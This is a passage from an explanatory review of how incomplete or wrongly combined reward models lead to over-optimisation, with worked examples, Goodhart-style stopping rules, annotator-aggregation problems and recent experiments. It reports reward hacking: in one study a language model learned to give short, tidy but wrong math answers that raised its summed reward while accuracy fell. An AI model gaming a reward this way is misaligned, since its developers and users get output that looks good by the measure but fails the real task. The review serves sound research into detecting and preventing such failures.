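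Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because attributes may have a floor that limits the damage. In his example, true value is x + y, the budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the agent optimises only x. The agent ends near (4.25, 0), which is worse than a start at (3, 3) but better than a start at (2, 2). Compactness is too strong because it excludes every true value with a lower limit, such as a product that can't fall below zero, even though the product's logarithm ranks outcomes identically and has no lower limit.

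Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. When it holds, optimising the incomplete reward eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The condition depends only on how people rank outcomes, so it gives the same result for a product and its logarithm. In the 12-unit example, the product meets the condition from any start with three positive scores. The sum of square roots doesn't meet it from (2, 2, 2) but does from (3, 3, 3), where the value would fall from 5.20 to 4.90.

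### When neglecting an objective is reasonable

An agent can be right to ignore an objective. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 60% chance that users care only about helpfulness and a 40% chance that they care only about safety, and can't find out which. The agent has 10 units to divide between a helpfulness score x and a safety score y. If value is proportional to the score users care about, the expected value is 0.6x + 0.4y. This is highest when all 10 units go to helpfulness, even though that choice has a 40% chance of being worthless.

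If value instead has diminishing returns, and equals the square root of whichever score matters, the expected value is 0.6√x + 0.4√y and the best split is about (6.9, 3.1). This split is worth 2.28 on average, compared with 1.90 for putting everything into helpfulness. People who fear that an agent will pursue one objective to an extreme are therefore partly assuming that real values have diminishing returns and that the learned reward has missed them.

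This defence of optimising expected value requires that the true rule be among the candidates and that the learning method not give it a low probability merely because it is complicated. The candidates also need comparable scales, or the one with the largest numbers will dominate. Mistakes do less harm when the agent can improve the objectives together, and more when the objectives directly conflict.

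### Goodhart's law and early stopping

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) tested how often this happens to agents in small simulated environments, such as grids and randomly connected states. They drew a true reward at random, then mixed in a second random reward in increasing proportions to create a series of wrong rewards. In 19.3% of the experiments, true return first rose and then fell as the agent optimised the wrong reward harder.

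Their explanation is geometric. The convex set of visit frequencies described earlier has flat faces. An optimiser first moves straight in the direction of the learned reward, which raises true return if the two rewards point less than 90 degrees apart. When it reaches the edge of the set, it has to move along a face, which can raise the learned return while lowering the true one.

This suggests a rule for stopping. Suppose the true reward points at most θ degrees away from the learned one, and the policy is moving at an angle φ to the learned reward. The true reward could then be as much as φ + θ away from the direction of movement. True return is certain to rise only if this total is below 90 degrees, which is the same as

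cos φ > sin θ.

Training should stop when the learned return gained per unit of movement drops below sin θ times the steepest possible rate. For instance, if three equally important objectives have unrelated rewards of the same size, leaving one out makes θ about 35 degrees, so the threshold is 58% of the steepest rate.

The stopping rule prevented a fall in true return in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops optimisation as soon as the return could start to fall under any reward within the allowed angle of the learned one, even if the true return would have kept rising. It also needs a reliable upper limit on θ, the angle between the learned and true rewards. The theory assumes that true rewards add up over steps, so it covers a weighted sum with the wrong weights but not a true objective that multiplies average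 returns together. The gradient of such a product changes from policy to policy, so its angle to the learned reward is not fixed.

### Why a low training error isn't enough

A reward model can be accurate on its training data and still lead to a bad policy, because optimisation makes rare responses common. Suppose ordinary responses have a true score of 5, which the model predicts correctly. One response in a thousand is flawed and has a true score of 0, but the model gives it 15. The average error on the original responses is only 0.015.

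Flawed outputs score 10 points more than the rest, so training with the usual KL penalty and τ = 1 multiplies their odds by e^10, or about 22,000.

| Penalty weight τ | Share of flawed responses | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1% | 5.00 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 4.96 |
| 2 | 13% | 4.35 |
| 1 | 96% | 0.22 |

The wrong combination rule can cause the same kind of failure. When the true reward is the product of two objectives, the best-fitting weighted sum scores (10, 1) at about 30 and (5, 5) at about 25. A policy that maximises this sum would prefer the lopsided response, although its true reward is 10 and the balanced response's is 25.

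In tasks with several steps, a small error in the learned reward can keep the agent in the wrong state indefinitely. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an example with an instrumental goal, a state that is valuable only because it leads to the real goal. If the learned reward gives even a little credit for being in that state, the best policy under that reward can be to stay there. Labellers who reward signs of progress could introduce this kind of error, although we can't tell from a constructed example how often they do.

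### When annotators weigh objectives differently

A single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons has to merge their trade-offs. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves that, if the data covers all pairs equally, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others.

Suppose annotators compare the earlier responses A = (9, 1), B = (4, 4) and C = (6, 3), where the first score is helpfulness and the second is safety. Sixty percent of them weight the two objectives equally, while 40% give helpfulness a weight of 0.35 and safety 0.65. They all rank the responses by weighted sum, without mistakes. The larger group ranks A above C above B, and the smaller group ranks C above B above A.

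| Response | Wins against the others | Average win rate | Average value to annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 4.52 |
| B | 40% against A, 0% against C | 20% | 4.00 |
| C | 40% against A, 100% against B | 70% | 4.32 |

The model ranks C first, although most annotators prefer A to C and A has the highest average value. If the developer had left B out of the data, the model would have ranked A first. The larger group could also get A ranked first by falsely claiming to prefer B to C, which would change the average win rates to 60% for A, 50% for B and 40% for C.

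The regret is small here, but it can be large when a minority cares much more than the majority. *Distributional Preference Learning* describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose mentioning the grants takes one point from 80% of users and gives the others 20. The average gain is 3.2 points per user, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving the grants out, so the model learns to omit them.

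No learning method can always correct this from comparisons alone. The same work proves that even unlimited comparisons can fail to reveal which option has the highest average value, because they don't record how strongly each person prefers one option to another. But if the differences between annotators affect every option in a similar way, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average value.

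### Experiments on over-optimised reward models

Experiments on over-optimisation usually replace people with a large "gold" reward model whose scores are treated as the truth. Researchers train a smaller reward model on the gold model's comparisons, then optimise a policy against the smaller model and track the policy's gold score. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that the gold score at first rises roughly with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, then levels off or falls.

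Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the gain from optimisation depends on the amount of comparison data. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, used each model to pick the highest-scoring of up to 8,192 responses, and recorded the best gold score reached. The gain in gold score over the starting policy grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase the gain by only about 40%. Their theory implies that the permitted divergence from the starting policy should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. They used a single gold score as the true reward, so the results don't separate errors in the combination rule from other errors.

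Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained one network with two outputs. One learned an overall score from ordinary comparisons, and the other learned to predict ratings of separate attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. When they optimised a small language model against this network, the gold score kept rising, whereas with a standard reward model it rose slowly and then fell.

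Using only the overall score worked about as well as averaging it with the attribute scores, which suggests that the improvement came from the ratings helping the network learn better features rather than from how it combined the attributes. Two separately trained models, combined only when scoring, did worse than a standard reward model when the researchers selected the best of many responses.

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) test the combining of rewards more directly in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems with three valid rewards, for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length, and added them with equal weights. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%. The model had learned to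 write short, correctly formatted but wrong answers, which earn two points out of three. Average accuracy on three test sets fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% after.

Yuan and colleagues then changed the weights during training to favour rewards that were low, unstable or no longer improving, and accuracy reached 60.7%. This is good evidence that a fixed sum can do harm even when each reward is valid. It is weaker evidence against sums in general, for two reasons:

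- With two other training algorithms, the same equal-weight sum reached 52.5% and 54.3%, so much of the damage depended on the algorithm.
- The only other fixed weights they report, 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the others, make a correct but long and badly formatted answer tie with a short, tidy, wrong one. A larger weight on accuracy might have worked better.

They didn't test a product or a minimum. A strict product would give zero reward to a short, tidy, wrong answer, but also to a correct answer in the wrong format. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) warns that such a product gives no signal when every response fails at least one check, which is the zero-score problem described earlier.

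*FACES* (2026), a study of emotional-support chatbots, isolates the effect of the scoring rule more cleanly. The researchers scored one set of responses on five dimensions, then used different rules to select the top quarter, or 457 responses per rule. Critical failures made up 2.4% of the selection under the equal-weight average and none under the geometric mean or the minimum. Responses selected by the latter two rules had average scores for strategy and outcome that were 3% to 5% lower. The test only selected existing responses, whereas training can produce new ones that exploit a rule's weaknesses.

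The choice of rule for combining scores matters less in some tasks. *Grounding the Score* (2026) describes a reward model that checks whether each step of a solution matches the image it refers to. When the model picked the best of eight solutions, this check helped by a similar amount under several ways of combining the step scores. Those scores all measure the reliability of one solution, so they may conflict less than helpfulness and safety do.

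None of these experiments fully isolates a wrongly recovered combination rule as the cause of over-optimisation. Among the training experiments, the drug-design study by Gao, Jeon and colleagues comes closest because it changed the rule and kept the same starting model. However, the researchers chose every rule themselves instead of learning it from comparisons. A decisive test would generate comparisons from a true reward that is a known product of two scores, fit both a sum and a product to those comparisons, and optimise each fitted reward while tracking the true one.

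### What each remedy fixes

A developer who can't tell which rule people use can choose a policy that does reasonably well under all the plausible ones. For example, under the earlier budget of x + 4y at most 20, the true value might be either x + y or √(xy). The best point for x + y yields nothing if the true value is √(xy), and the best point for √(xy) yields only 62.5% of the best value if the true value is x + y. A compromise near (15.5, 1.1) achieves about 83% of the best value under either rule.

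*Distributional Preference Learning* applies a similar idea to disagreement in the data. Its models learn a range of scores for each response, and a cautious developer can rank responses by the bottom 1% of that range. In one version, ranking this way gave the 13.4% jailbreak rate cited earlier, while ranking by the average gave 32.1% with the same accuracy on helpfulness. Developers can also use the learned ranges to detect when a dataset mixes objectives. In another version, the response explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness data and 77% for harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

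Uncertainty over rules doesn't help with an objective that every candidate rule omits. Neth likewise argues that several measures used together can all miss something that nobody can measure. A very cautious rule can also make training harder. *Risk-Sensitive Reward Composition for Conditional GFlowNets* (2026) studies models that generate varied candidates in proportion to their reward. In one test, a strict minimum gave 89.6% of candidates the same lowest reward, compared with 38.7% for the geometric mean.

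Cautious optimisation can limit the damage from errors that nobody has identified, including omitted objectives. In the earlier example, a stronger penalty kept the flawed responses rare, and early stopping works similarly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an agent that leaves every omitted attribute at its current level. In the 12-unit example, such an agent would move from (2, 2, 2) to (5, 5, 2) and raise the product from 8 to 50, not far short of the maximum of 64. This approach is difficult because the agent has to avoid affecting things that its reward leaves out.

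A simpler policy is to stop optimising when outcomes get worse. Neth considers this plausible but warns that harm may be hard to notice, appear late or have another cause. Stopping also does not correct the learned reward, so the developer gives up some of the possible improvement.

Fresh comparisons can correct the reward itself, especially if they involve responses close to those the trained policy gives. Someone who multiplies the scores would strongly prefer (5.5, 5.5, 1) to the policy's (6, 6, 0), because the product is 30.25 rather than 0. That one comparison reveals the missing objective, which the original data could not do because none of its responses differed in honesty.

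Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how repeated updates could reach the best state. At each update, the person finds the attributes with the highest and lowest benefit per unit of resources, and the agent shifts resources only between those two. Their proof assumes true value is concave and resource costs are convex. A related guarantee covers an agent that wastes no resources but may reduce omitted attributes. It requires the agent to move slowly enough for people to update the reward before optimising it lowers true value. For a language model, this would mean alternating short periods of training with new rounds of comparison.

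Neth objects that the method requires people to measure every attribute at some point and to know how much each one matters, when people usually simplify a reward because they can't do this. Fresh comparisons require less, because labellers only have to recognise which of two responses is better. But if labellers make different trade-offs, more answers from the same labellers would still produce a ranking by Borda count. Labellers also can't correct for harm they don't see in the responses.
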